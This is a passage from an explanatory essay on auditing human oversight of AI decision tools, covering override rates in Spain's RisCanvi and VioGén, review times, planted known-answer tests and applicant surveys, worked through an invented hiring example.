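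If five inmates each have a one in five chance of reoffending, four of them will probably not reoffend, and nobody can say beforehand which four, so it would be unfair to conclude that the officials carelessly missed the other 92 per cent. Agreeing with the tool may also be sensible. *A comparative user study of human predictions in algorithm-supported recidivism risk assessment* (Portela, Castillo and colleagues, 2024) found that people predicted reoffending more accurately with support from a version of RisCanvi. The calculation is also rough because it combines figures from different years, and one of RisCanvi's creators told Euronews (2024) that the algorithm had changed substantially since 2015.

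The formula therefore works best when an error is visible in the file at the time, such as a miscalculated benefit or an overlooked qualification. For forecasts, the auditor has to define an error as a score that well-informed experts would have rejected on the same evidence. A hiring audit needs this definition too, because nobody finds out how a rejected applicant would have done in the job.

An override rate also leaves out people who were never assessed. Ara's *A study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents* (2025) reports that 7,302 inmates of Catalan prisons were involved in violent incidents between 2017 and 2022. Of these, 5,785 had no valid risk assessment at the time, so officials had no valid score to accept or override. The Catalan government said it would update the algorithm during 2025, but a better algorithm would not by itself ensure that inmates are assessed.

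### VioGén's 95 per cent

Spanish police use VioGén to estimate the risk that a victim of domestic violence will suffer further abuse. Officers are usually reported to keep its score in 95 per cent of cases. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* attributes this figure to a 2014 study. The figure is also prominent in Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, an external audit that relied on reverse engineering. Officials gave the New York Times about the same figure for an article that The Star reprinted as *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024). The EDPS cited 95 per cent in 2025, and Sanz Gallardo's *AI that suggests solutions* did so in 2026. Many of these reports may rely on one measurement that is more than a decade old, although the officials may have had newer data.

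Spain's interior ministry dismissed Eticas' audit because it rested on only 31 interviews, compared with more than five million risk assessments, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database. That is a reasonable objection to generalising from the audit about victims' experiences, but it does little to undermine the 95 per cent figure, which officials have also given.

A more serious limitation is that the figure doesn't show how officers reach their decisions. A researcher quoted in the BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed* says "we don't have good answers" on this. The EDPS accepts that high agreement may reflect trust in the tool, but says it also raises doubts about whether officers exercise their own judgement.

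The New York Times found that a judicial review had covered 98 women killed after a VioGén assessment, and that VioGén had rated 55 of them at negligible or low risk. (Sanz Gallardo gives this as 55 of 247, but 247 is the total number of women killed after an assessment since 2007.) An auditor would want to know whether officers considered raising those 55 scores. According to AlgorithmWatch, officers have the power to increase the score, so an override rate for the lowest scores alone would be much more useful than an average across all risk levels.

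The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025) reports that the Spanish government announced a major overhaul of VioGén in January 2025, after questions about its effectiveness. The new protocol, set out in the Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), took effect on 30 June 2025. According to Sanz Gallardo, VioGén 2 has no "no risk" category and requires officers to gather more information about the victim's circumstances. Because the questions and categories have changed, the earlier 95 per cent figure is not good evidence of how officers use the new system.

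### Where the overrides are

If an employer keeps a decision log, its auditor can calculate separate override rates for different outcomes, reviewers, workloads and levels of AI confidence, instead of relying on a single average. The examples below use invented numbers, and each divides the same 200 overrides differently.

At our employer, an amber score carries no recommendation, so managers can override only the 6,000 reds and 1,000 greens. Suppose they rejected 190 greens and advanced 10 reds. The employer could report an override rate of 2 per cent of all applications, or 2.9 per cent of those with a recommendation. But the rate is 19 per cent for greens and 0.17 per cent for reds. The managers do use their own judgement, but almost only on applicants the tool favours.

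The auditor can also check which files managers opened. They opened 300 red files and advanced 10 of those applicants, or 3.3 per cent. They advanced nobody from the 5,700 they left unopened. If the unopened files were similar to the opened ones, managers who read them would have advanced about 190 more people. This estimate may well be too high, because managers probably chose to open the more promising red files. The employer could test the estimate by asking managers to read a random sample of 300 unopened files.

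Rates for individual reviewers show whether an applicant's chances depend on who handles the application. The employer's 25 managers handle 400 applications each and make 8 overrides each on average. Suppose five of them make 32 each and the other twenty make 2 each. If the software assigns applications at random, nearly all of this difference must come from the managers. The five may be catching errors that their colleagues miss or rejecting good applicants on a whim, so the auditor should read some of their files before praising them. Small counts also vary by chance. A manager who overrides 0.5 per cent of outputs on average would still make no overrides in about one year in seven.

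Workload can explain a change in the override rate over time. Suppose managers override 80 of 2,000 outputs in quiet weeks, or 4 per cent, and 120 of 8,000 in busy weeks, or 1.5 per cent. At the quiet-week rate, they would have overridden 320 outputs in the busy weeks, 200 more than they did. If the applications are similar, the most likely explanation is that managers in a hurry accept outputs they would otherwise question. But the busy weeks might coincide with a graduate intake whose applications the tool handles better. The auditor can test both explanations by having someone independently judge a sample of applications from each period.

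The override rate should usually vary with the AI's confidence too. The employer's tool marks applicants red below 50, so a score of 48 is a close call and a score of 8 is not. If the tool makes most of its mistakes near the threshold, careful managers should override scores of 48 more often than scores of 8. A flat rate would suggest that their overrides have little to do with the tool's mistakes. The EDPS recommends giving operators confidence scores and sampling more decisions where confidence is low. This is sensible, but an auditor should still sample some of the very low scores. If the tool badly misreads answers by people writing in a second language, it may give them an 8, and managers who think hard only about close calls will not notice.

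Two hundred overrides are too few to split in all these ways at once. The 10 overrides of red scores average fewer than one per manager, which is too few to compare individuals. An auditor may do better to choose two or three comparisons before seeing the data, since trying every combination will produce one that looks alarming by chance.

### Agreement before and after seeing the tool's answer

Even detailed override rates count only the disagreements that remain after reviewers have seen the AI's answer. Agudo and colleagues describe RisCanvi's interface as having two buttons, one to validate the assessment and one to modify it. Officials see the assessment first and never record a judgement of their own. In the researchers' experiments with simulated criminal cases, wrong AI advice reduced people's accuracy more when they received it before giving their own judgement than when they received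 it afterwards.

The employer could measure this influence if managers recorded a provisional view on a random 1,000 applications before the label appeared. Suppose their first views differ from the tool's recommendation in 120 cases, but their final decisions differ in only 20. The override rate is still 2 per cent, but managers gave up 100 of their 120 disagreements. If they had started with only 22, they would have given up just two, which would suggest that the label had little influence. Managers may be right to give up a disagreement, because the recommendation may reflect something they missed. The auditor should read some of the 100 cases to see whether the manager's first view or the recommendation was right.

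### How long reviewers take

Review times have a different weakness. They are much better evidence of neglect than of care. If an insurer's doctor signs off 600 refusals of treatment in an hour, she spends an average of six seconds on each, which is too short to read a ten-page medical file. But if she spends ten minutes on each, she might be reading the file closely, answering emails or waiting for the software to load.

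A very short review time can be much stronger evidence of carelessness than a long one is of care. Suppose careful reviewers finish in under 30 seconds in 1 per cent of cases and careless reviewers in 60 per cent. If the auditor starts by thinking that a review is equally likely to be careful or careless, a time under 30 seconds raises the probability of carelessness to about 98 per cent. Now suppose careful reviewers take more than five minutes in half of their cases, and careless reviewers in a fifth of theirs because they leave files open while doing something else. From the same starting point, a time over five minutes raises the probability of care only to about 71 per cent. These figures are invented, but the same asymmetry will arise wherever it is easier to waste time than to read impossibly fast.

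The Polish figures show how much an auditor can infer from short interviews. Counsellors had to fill in 16 of the software's 24 questions from what people said in the interview. Official statistics from December 2014 put the average interview at 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds per question. In 2015, 69 per cent of interviews lasted four minutes or less, which leaves an average of 15 seconds at most to ask each question, hear the answer and choose an option. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska reasonably suspect that counsellors did not ask some of the questions directly. These times cover the whole interview, so counsellors can have had very little time left to consider whether the resulting profile was right.

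A short review time can still have an innocent explanation. A manager might reject an applicant in ten seconds because the applicant lacks a driving licence that the job requires. Another might have read the answers the previous day and returned only to record the decision. The EDPS also notes that some checks need less time than others. Confirming that a photograph shows someone driving is quicker than judging whether the driver is breaking the law. Before reporting neglect, the auditor should set a minimum time for each type of decision, add up all the sessions in which the reviewer had the file open, and look at the files with the shortest times. The share of reviews below the minimum is again more informative than the average.

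Auditors can also compare how long reviewers take to agree with the tool and to override it. If a manager can accept a red score with one click but needs three minutes to justify an override, a busy manager has a reason to agree regardless of the merits, as Poland's counsellors did. The employer could require an equally specific reason for accepting the tool's rejection, since it has to give the applicant that reason anyway under claim 4. Dropping the requirement to justify overrides would be a poor solution, because auditors need those reasons.

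## Testing reviewers with cases whose answer is known

An auditor can use a known-answer test to measure how many of a tool's mistakes reviewers let through, which override rates and review times do not show. The test gives reviewers cases for which experts have already established the correct outcome, some with a wrong AI output attached. The employer's claim 3, that managers corrected at least 80 per cent of the tool's errors, depends on such a test.

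### Fictional threats in airport baggage

Many airports already test their security officers this way. Officers inspect X-ray images of bags, but real bombs and guns are so rare that an officer could miss them for years without anyone finding out. "Threat image projection" software therefore inserts the X-ray image of a weapon into the image of an ordinary passenger's bag. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) explains that officers detect a smaller share of threats when threats are rare, so the projected threats and the feedback on them help keep officers alert. Airports also calculate each officer's hit rate, the share of projected threats detected. Under EU rules, officers who fall below a minimum rate must retrain and pass an image test before they return to screening.

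At the airport in the study, officers detected 88 per cent of the projected threats. But 51 officers rated a sample of 600 images and judged that 34 per cent had a visible flaw or showed an unrealistic scenario. A weapon might seem to pass through the heel of a shoe, or a gun might lie on top of a small purse, where no attacker would hide it. These problems affected 65 per cent of images with loose items in a tray, but only 8 per cent of those with a bag. An officer who learns to recognise bad fakes can get a high hit rate without being good at finding weapons.

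Data protection regulators have suggested similar exercises for people who review AI outputs. One option the ICO lists is "mystery shopping", in which the organisation supplies deliberately misleading information if the reviewer disagrees with the AI. Read literally, this tests whether reviewers stand by a sound disagreement more than whether they notice errors. The ICO also expects a test plan to state the sampling method, sample size, target accuracy and tolerance, but doesn't suggest any figures. The EDPS recommends regularly injecting anomalies as a "red team" exercise and recording how accurately and quickly operators respond, provided this harms neither their performance nor any individual. It lists these exercises as an aid to vigilance, so an organisation that runs them may not have planned enough cases to measure operators' performance.

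### Running the test at our employer

The employer first has to find some errors, and real ones from earlier years are better than invented ones. A red label attached to a strong application might be a mistake the tool would never make, and managers might spot it too easily. To find real errors, an experienced recruiter could read old applications without seeing their scores. Two colleagues could then independently read the ones the tool seems to have scored wrongly, along with some it seems to have scored correctly. Only files on which all three agree would enter the test. The employer should also replace names and other identifying details, since the applicants did not write their answers to help test staff.

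Next, the employer mixes the test files into ordinary work. With 100 errors and 200 correct outputs, each of the 25 managers would get 12 files over the year, four of them wrong. The files should arrive on the usual dashboard, because managers given them in a training room would read them all, whereas at work they open only 300 of the 6,000 red files. If they treat the planted red files the same way, they will leave 95 per cent unopened, and each unopened error counts as a miss. They could score 80 per cent in the training room and under 5 per cent on red files at work, so claim 3 needs to include where the test took place.

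Nobody should attach a false score to a live application, because a manager who missed the error would reject a real person. The software also has to remove fictional applicants before a manager compares finalists, or a strong fake could take someone's interview. It must keep the test decisions out of any data that the provider uses to retrain the tool. At five minutes per file, the test takes each manager an extra hour a year, which the employer should add to the existing time allowance. For urgent decisions, such as emergency care, a simulated queue may be the only safe option, although reviewers will know that it isn't real.

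Finally, the auditor counts the results. Suppose the employer gave managers enough time to open every file, and they corrected 75 of the 100 errors and wrongly overrode 10 of the 200 correct outputs. They caught 75 per cent of the errors, with a false alarm rate of 5 per cent. An error does not count as caught if the manager wrote down a doubt but still followed the tool.

The auditor needs both rates, because a manager who overrode every output would catch all the errors. Overall accuracy can also mislead, because a manager who approved every output would be right on 200 of the 300 files, or 67 per cent. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) deals with a similar problem in job tests that let candidates use AI. It estimates an "AI floor" for each question, which is the success rate of a candidate who relies on the easiest available strategy,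 such as copying the AI's answer. An employer that reports its reviewers' accuracy should likewise report the accuracy of approving every output.

### Ability and willingness to override

A manager may let errors through because she can't recognise them or because she is reluctant to override the tool. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes using signal detection theory to separate these causes. Sensitivity is how well people can detect errors, and response bias is how readily they report one, given the evidence they perceive.

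In the standard model, every output gives the reviewer a stronger or weaker impression that something is wrong. Some correct outputs look suspicious and some errors look fine, so the impressions form two overlapping bell curves of equal width. The reviewer overrides when the impression is stronger than a certain threshold. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them:

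d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of errors that reviewers catch, F is their false alarm rate, and z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. For the managers, z(0.75) is 0.674 and z(0.05) is −1.645, so d′ is about 2.32 and c about 0.49. A d′ of zero would mean they could not tell errors from correct outputs at all. Their positive c means they lean towards accepting the tool's recommendations.

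| Invented reviewers | Errors caught | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The managers in the test | 75% | 5% | 2.32 | 0.49 |
| Equally able, but readier to override | 88% | 12% | 2.32 | 0.00 |
| Suspicious of nearly everything | 95% | 60% | 1.39 | −0.95 |
| Overriding 5% at random | 5% | 5% | 0.00 | 1.64 |

The suspicious reviewers catch the most errors, but they are worse than the managers at telling errors from correct outputs. The two measures also suggest different remedies. Reviewers with a low d′ may need more information, time or training. If both d′ and c are high, reviewers can probably recognise errors but hesitate to act, perhaps because overrides lower their ratings. The software's design can also affect the threshold. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that two kinds of AI support can produce equal performance while leading people to demand different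 amounts of evidence before they decide.

The best threshold depends partly on how often the tool is wrong. If 10 per cent of its 7,000 recommendations to reject or advance someone are wrong, following it every time produces 700 wrong decisions. The managers would miss 175 of these errors and create 315 new ones, for a total of 490. The equally able reviewers who override more readily would make about 860 wrong decisions, which is worse than having no review.

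If only 1 per cent of recommendations are wrong, even the managers' review increases the number of wrong decisions, from 70 with the tool alone to about 364. The employer might still prefer the review, because advancing a weak applicant by mistake wastes one interview, whereas wrongly rejecting a strong one may deprive that person of a job. The employer would have to defend this trade-off openly, and it shouldn't tell applicants that human review makes the process more accurate.

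### How many errors to plant

The managers' score of 75 out of 100 only estimates how they would do on similar errors. The Wilson method, a standard calculation, gives a 95 per cent interval of roughly 66 to 82 per cent. Claim 3 is false as written because it describes the test result, but the managers' underlying rate could still be just above 80 per cent. They would have to catch at least 87 of the 100 errors to show with 95 per cent confidence that it exceeds 80 per cent.

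An auditor needs a longer run of successes to verify a stricter promise. By the same calculation as for the sample of 60 red files, reviewers who miss 5 per cent of errors would catch 59 in a row only about 4.8 per cent of the time. After 59 straight successes, an auditor can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the miss rate is below 5 per cent, but 58 are not quite enough. If the reviewers miss one error, the auditor needs 93 cases to reach the same conclusion.

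Each manager sees only four planted errors, which is far too few to judge managers individually. If a manager catches three, the interval runs from about 30 to 95 per cent, so it would be unfair to discipline anyone over the result. If she catches all four, d′ becomes infinite, and statisticians usually add half a case to each count to avoid this. The employer could save money by planting 20 errors and showing each one to five managers, but 100 results from 20 files contain less information than 100 results from different files. Peh and colleagues note that people's scores on practical tests depend heavily on which tasks they happen to get. With a modest correlation of 0.2 between results on the same file, the interval around 75 per cent would widen to about 62 to 85. Managers who get the same files might also tell each other about them.

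Managers would probably catch a larger share of errors in a short, intensive test than in their ordinary work. If a third of the files in an afternoon session are wrong, the managers will soon start looking for errors, whereas a real error may follow dozens of correct outputs. Spreading four planted errors among each manager's 400 real applications keeps the test closer to ordinary work, though the results take a year to collect.

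The employer should tell managers that it plants test files, but not which ones. Knowing this may change how managers work. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* found that such warnings make people less likely to absorb an AI's bias. Extra care is welcome if managers also give it to real applicants, but not if they recognise the planted files and treat only those more carefully. The auditor can ask managers to mark any file they think is planted, and can compare the test results with how often managers override the tool in their normal work. If the tool is wrong 10 per cent of the time, managers who catch 75 per cent of its errors and wrongly override 5 per cent of its correct recommendations should override about 12 per cent overall. If the log shows 2 per cent, they probably treat test files differently, or the tool makes fewer mistakes than the auditor assumed.

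### Decisions with no agreed answer

Unlike a benefit calculation, a hiring decision may have no single correct answer, because two good recruiters can disagree about an applicant. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that nobody can show a decision was biased without knowing what the unbiased outcome would have been. For our employer, requiring agreement among three recruiters solves only part of this problem. If they agree on 60 per cent of the files, the test covers only those clearer cases and doesn't measure how managers handle the other 40 per cent. The employer should publish the rate of agreement next to the catch rate. The recruiters might also share a prejudice, in which case managers would lose marks for resisting it.

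Before auditors test whether reviewers notice unfairness, the employer has to choose a standard of fairness, because without one the auditors can't mark the reviewers' answers right or wrong. Laux and Ruschemeier borrow an example from Langer, Baum and Schlicker in which a tool invites three of ten women and four of ten men to interviews. The women's rate is 75 per cent of the men's, below the 80 per cent minimum set by a common rule of thumb. But inviting one more woman would have made the rates equal, so a reviewer could reasonably see nothing wrong.

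Researchers can test reviewers without a right answer by looking for patterns across many decisions. Wilson, Sim and colleagues, in *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), asked 528 people to screen candidates for 16 occupations with help from simulated AI systems that preferred some races to others. The candidates' résumés were equal, according to HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, so no single choice was a mistake, but a consistent preference for one race would show bias. HR Dive reports that participants followed even severely biased systems about 90 per cent of the time. An employer could adapt this method by planting pairs of equally strong applications with different names and AI scores.

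People who search for candidates themselves may do better. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) compared methods on a real recruitment platform and found that recruiters who searched the database by hand produced lists that were fairer by gender than the AI's, especially when they deliberated more. Finding candidates is a different task from correcting a machine's list, so the result is only weak evidence that our employer's managers would notice a biased score. But it does give the employer a reason to find out how those managers decide when they see no score.

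### Blind reviews and decisions without the AI

In a blind second review, another manager decides a real case without seeing the AI's score or the first decision. This can reveal mistakes that nobody thought to plant, and the employer can correct them before anyone loses an interview. The EDPS recommends that more than one person independently check decisions with legal or other serious effects. But agreement between reviewers is weaker evidence than it appears, because two managers who each reject 90 per cent of applicants at random will agree on 82 per cent of them.

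The EDPS also suggests periodically testing operators without the automated system. The employer could remove the scores from some files whose answer is known, then compare how well the managers do alone, how well the tool does alone, and how well the two do together. It needs all three results to tell whether the combination improves on either.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, analysed 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. This shortfall was 0.27 in tasks where people chose between set options, as reviewers usually do.

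The effect of combining people with AI depended on which was better at the task alone. When people were better, the combination outperformed them by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, the combination did 0.54 worse than the AI alone. In one study, the AI identified fake hotel reviews 73 per cent of the time, people 55 per cent, and the two together 69 per cent. For bird photographs, the AI scored 73 per cent, people 81 per cent, and the two together 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

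This is awkward for the many employers that buy a tool because they think it will outperform their managers. However, the results varied widely between experiments, and most came from research settings with AI that is now several years old. On average, explanations and confidence scores made no significant difference, so adding them to the dashboard may not solve the problem.

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer experiment, in which 48 physicians used an AI tool to classify 40 heart recordings as normal or abnormal. The physicians read that the AI had been 96 per cent accurate in validation, but its actual accuracy fell from 90 per cent in the first ten recordings to 60, 50 and finally zero. The physicians' accuracy with the AI fell from 81 to 58 per cent. They corrected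 some of its errors, but once it deteriorated they did worse with it than the unaided baseline. Afterwards, only 12.5 per cent mentioned the decline without prompting.

Half of the physicians had to record their own answer before they saw the AI's. This did not help overall, and in the last ten recordings they did worse than the others, at 52 per cent against 65. But in the experiments by Agudo and colleagues, wrong advice did less damage when people made their own judgement first. The physicians' study was small, more than a third of its participants were final-year students, and a real system might fail less suddenly. Even so, an employer that makes managers write a provisional view can't assume they will stick to it. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) favours combining independent human and AI judgements instead of using the AI as an adviser. Our employer could do this by sending a second manager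 every case in which the first manager's initial view disagrees with the tool's score.

Schlicker and colleagues offer two possible definitions of success: people with AI should do better than the AI alone, or at least no worse than people alone. In the first ten recordings, the physicians did not meet the first definition, since they scored 81 per cent and the AI scored 90. When the AI was failing, they did better than the AI alone but worse than people alone. An employer has to choose its definition before the test, or it can report whichever comparison looks better.

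The auditor should report catch rates for wrongly red and wrongly green files separately, because reviewers may miss one kind of error more often than the other. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave 1,339 Greek teachers a piece of student work with a planted grade of 5 out of 10. The work deserved either 8 or 2, and a list showed which answers were correct. When the grade was too harsh, teachers' revised marks were further from the fair one if the label said that an AI, not a colleague, had given it. The difference was 0.30 points, or 22 per cent, in the paper's regression, but only 0.20 points in the raw averages. When the grade was too generous, the label made no significant difference. If hiring managers behave the same way, they will be least likely to correct the errors that hurt applicants most.

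### Asking reviewers to explain themselves

A manager can reach the right answer by luck or for a bad reason, so an auditor may also want to question her. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes a method for laboratories where AI writes most of the code. Independent auditors choose a piece of work, give the people responsible too little notice to learn it from scratch, and question them in a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes. The staff may use software to display their work, but not to produce answers. The auditors ask follow-up questions to expose rehearsed replies, then grade the audit as a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. A failure pauses any release that depends on the work, but does not count against individuals in performance reviews.

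The proposal concerns research teams, where it is enough for one person to understand each part. In hiring, each manager would have to explain their own decisions. The auditor could pick a few rejections from the past week and ask the manager what in the applicant's answers led to each one, and what would have changed the decision. Manager 17 rejected applicant 4817 for a "low score for resilience". He would fail if he could only repeat the score, but he might pass if he could point to an answer in which she described giving up on a difficult customer.

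The auditor should begin without showing the manager the file, because he could reread it and find a reason he didn't have at the time. The auditor should also compare the manager's explanation with his original note. Articulate managers have an advantage in this test, and Bodkin and colleagues advise auditors to allow for anxiety, disabilities and language fluency. They report no trial of their method. The method relies on what staff tell the auditor, which the PCAOB ranks as the weakest kind of evidence, but it is harder to pass than an ordinary interview about company procedures.

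### Checklists or tests

Known-answer tests take far more effort than confirming that a policy exists. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares checklists with tests. A checklist might cover whether reviewers have had training on automation bias and whether there is a stop button. It is quick and cheap, but an organisation can tick every box without having effective oversight. Testing gives evidence that oversight works, but it requires specialist skills, the results may not apply in another setting, and nobody knows how often to repeat it.

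Preparing the test could take our employer longer than the 200 hours it currently allows for reviewing all 10,000 applications. If the tool is wrong about 10 per cent of applicants, the first recruiter has to read about 1,000 old files to find 100 errors. At ten minutes each, that takes 167 hours, and the two colleagues need another 100 hours to check the 300 test files. At the same error rate, a firm with 200 applicants a year would have only about 20 errors to use. The provider or a trade body could supply a shared set of cases, but each firm would still have to test its own managers, and a provider has an interest in choosing errors that are easy to spot.

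Walter (2023) takes the stricter position that organisations should rely on human overseers only where they have proved effective in the case at hand. An opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine calls for a test of human oversight in every high-risk use of AI. Laux and Ruschemeier are more doubtful about tests as legal evidence. They argue that a single decision rarely proves automation bias and that re-enacting the review afterwards would probably cost too much, so they expect courts to rely on experts who examine records and working conditions. An annual audit has an advantage over a lawsuit because the employer can plan the test before anything goes wrong.

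Langer, Lazar and Baum suggest combining the approaches, for instance by adding a test when a checklist gives an unclear result. But a checklist can give a clear result that is wrong. In the ICO's case study, the training told the manager to review every score, so an item on whether the training covered this would have been ticked. It makes more sense to look for failures with quick checks, and to run a test when a safeguard passes them and the decisions matter enough. An auditor who learns from the log that managers left 5,700 red files unopened can conclude, without planting any errors, that they are not catching the tool's mistakes in those files.

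If the employer gives managers more time and they start opening every file, the log will no longer be enough to tell whether they are reviewing the files properly, and a test becomes worth running. The employer should repeat the test after any major update to the tool, using errors that the new version makes. Managers who had learned to catch the old version's misreadings of second-language answers might miss the new version's mistakes.

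## Evidence from the people affected

Our employer's log can show that it sent applicant 4817 a reason for her rejection, but not whether she understood the reason or what happened when she rang to dispute it. To find that out, an auditor has to survey applicants, study their complaints and appeals, or pose as an applicant and see who answers.

Applicants can describe how an employer dealt with them more reliably than how it reached its decision. Revealing Reality's *Understanding public perceptions towards automated decision-making in recruitment* (2025), which the ICO commissioned, describes four online focus groups with 33 UK adults who had recently applied for jobs. Most thought employers commonly used automated decisions, but none could recall seeing information about it while applying. They guessed from clues, such as a very quick rejection or identical emails from different employers.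 These clues are weak, because a busy recruiter also sends template emails, and an employer can program its software to wait three days before rejecting anyone. The groups were small, and the researchers recruited one of them for its negative views of automation, so the findings cannot show how common any opinion is.

An auditor should ask applicants about the notice, reasons and replies they received, but rely on the log to establish who or what made the decision.

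### Questionnaires about respect

Psychologists use the term "interactional justice" for how far people feel a decision-maker treated them with dignity and respect. They distinguish it from whether the procedure was fair and the outcome deserved. Jason Colquitt published scales for these perceptions in 2001. In *Medical AI and human dignity* (2022), Formosa, Rogers and colleagues used Colquitt's four questions on interactional justice, including "Has the healthcare professional treated you with dignity?" People answer from 1, "to a small extent", to 5, "to a large extent". A separate scale covers the outcome, with statements such as "The outcome I received is acceptable."

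The four answers were closely related, with a reliability coefficient of 0.85 out of 1. The questions therefore seem to measure the same thing, but it could be politeness or relief at good news. Whether they measure dignity is a question of construct validity, which is how well a measure captures the intended concept.

The 18-item Workplace Dignity Scale addresses dignity more directly. Lucas and Thomas (2018), in *Development and validation of the workplace dignity scale*, started with focus groups of 62 people and a panel of 11 experts, then tested the questions in surveys of 401 and 542 people. *Validating the workplace dignity scale* (2020) repeated the validation with 812 US workers, using a method and analysis registered in advance. Dignity scores were related to other measures, such as incivility at work, in the expected directions, but the statistical model behind the scale met only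 some of the researchers' criteria for a good fit. The replication also suggested that "indignity", which the scale treats as a separate factor, might be an artefact of the method, so an employer that reported high dignity and low indignity as separate results might be counting one result twice.

*Dignity at the Workplace* (Tiwari and Sharma, 2019) presents another scale, developed at a management school in India. Both scales are for employees, who deal with their managers every week. An applicant may receive only two emails, so our employer would have to adapt the questions and validate them again. It could start by giving the adapted questions to 100 rejected applicants who received a reason drawn from their own answers and 100 who received a template. If the two groups gave similar scores, the questionnaire would be a poor way to check claim 4, which promises everyone an individual reason.

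### Human and AI decisions compared

Much of what researchers know about how people experience AI decisions comes from imaginary cases. Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, asked 19 people in a UK city to think aloud about 15 such cases, including refused loans, missed promotions and frozen bank accounts. Many found the decisions impersonal, and one called the system "rude". Every decision was unfavourable and made by a computer, so the study can't show whether people would have minded the same decisions less from a human. The researchers also dropped some standard questions about respectful treatment, partly because they made little sense when asked about a computer.

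Binns and colleagues then tested four styles of explanation online. When 325 people each saw only one style, or no explanation, differences between the cases obscured any effect of the explanation. Differences between styles appeared mainly when another 65 people could compare all four. Real applicants also receive only one rejection email each, so they may rate a poor explanation as acceptable because they have nothing to compare it with. An auditor could show them two anonymised emails, one with a specific reason and one without, and ask which is closer to what they received.

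Formosa and colleagues did compare humans with AI. They collected 1,191 responses from 478 North American adults, who each read two or three short medical stories. In some stories the participants needed a diagnosis, and in others a scarce kidney or ventilator. They varied whether a health professional or an AI app made the decision, and whether the result was favourable. The table gives average ratings for the kidney and ventilator stories, which most resemble hiring because there is not enough for everyone. The last column comes from a separate scale that includes the statement that the decision-maker "is treating me as if I were an object".

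| Decision-maker and result | Respectful treatment (1 to 5) | Dehumanising treatment (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Human, granted | 3.55 | 2.62 |
| AI, granted | 3.37 | 3.31 |
| Human, refused | 3.06 | 3.01 |
| AI, refused | 2.80 | 3.52 |

People rated their treatment as about half a point more respectful when they got the kidney or ventilator, whether a human or an AI decided. Replacing the human with an AI changed the respect score by 0.18 to 0.26 points, which was not statistically significant. In the diagnosis stories, the decision-maker mattered more. People who received no diagnosis gave their treatment a respect score of 3.55 when a human decided and 3.14 when an AI did.

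An earlier experiment by some of the same researchers covered personnel decisions, such as hiring, promotion and dismissal. Its 446 participants rated treatment by a manager as more respectful than treatment by an algorithm when the decision was favourable, but the difference was not significant when it was unfavourable. They also judged the same evidence differently depending on the result. Praise for basing the decision on data made up 26 per cent of the themes in comments on favourable decisions and 13 per cent in comments on unfavourable ones.

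This is a problem for auditors because most of the relevant applicants in a hiring audit were rejected. If these results apply to them, asking whether they were treated respectfully will hardly distinguish those a manager considered from those nobody considered. The dehumanisation scale looks more promising because, in the table, its scores vary more with the decision-maker than with the outcome. But the researchers told participants who or what had made the decision, while real applicants usually have to guess, so their answers may only show whether they suspect a machine made it.

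### Why satisfaction scores mislead

Suppose one hospital lets an AI allocate ventilators and grants 80 per cent of requests, while another leaves the decision to doctors and has enough ventilators for only 20 per cent. If their patients answered like the participants in the table, the hospital using AI would look better on respectful treatment, averaging 3.26 against 3.16, even though patients rated the doctors higher than the AI both when they got a ventilator and when they didn't.

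The simplest remedy is to report scores separately for each outcome and compare rejected applicants only with other rejected applicants. This would remove the hospitals' false ranking. It works less well when applicants are rejected at different stages, because someone who fails after a final interview has lost more than someone who fails at the first stage. The employer could also survey applicants before they know the result, but they could then judge only the notice and the application form.

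Answers to factual questions depend less on how disappointed a person is. An applicant should give the same answer to "Did the email mention anything you had written?" whether furious or cheerful, and the auditor can check that answer against the email. Some disrespect, such as a sarcastic tone on the phone, is hard to capture with factual questions.

Low expectations can also raise scores. A job seeker who applied through employers' websites told Revealing Reality, "I probably get, a 1% response rate." Someone used to hearing nothing may give top marks to a polite template. The focus groups did not test this, but it is a plausible reason to distrust a high average. To check for this, an auditor can ask respondents to rate a standard fictional case too, such as an applicant who receives a polite rejection without a reason. Suppose our employer's applicants rate their own treatment 4.2 and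 the fictional case 4.0, while another employer's applicants give 3.6 and 2.0. The second employer has the lower score but probably treats people better. This correction assumes that people judge both cases by the same standard. Even if they do, it can't show how much respect they are owed, so the employer also needs fixed criteria, such as giving everyone a true reason for the decision.

A government survey cited by the ICO found that 91 per cent of UK adults had concerns about computers making important decisions without human input. An employer that clearly tells applicants about its AI tool may therefore get lower satisfaction scores than one that hides it, so an auditor shouldn't accept applicants' satisfaction as a substitute for evidence that they received notice.

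A survey of new recruits would miss low-scoring applicants, who the ICO found were the least likely to get a proper human review. A random sample of rejected applicants is better, but many of them will not reply.

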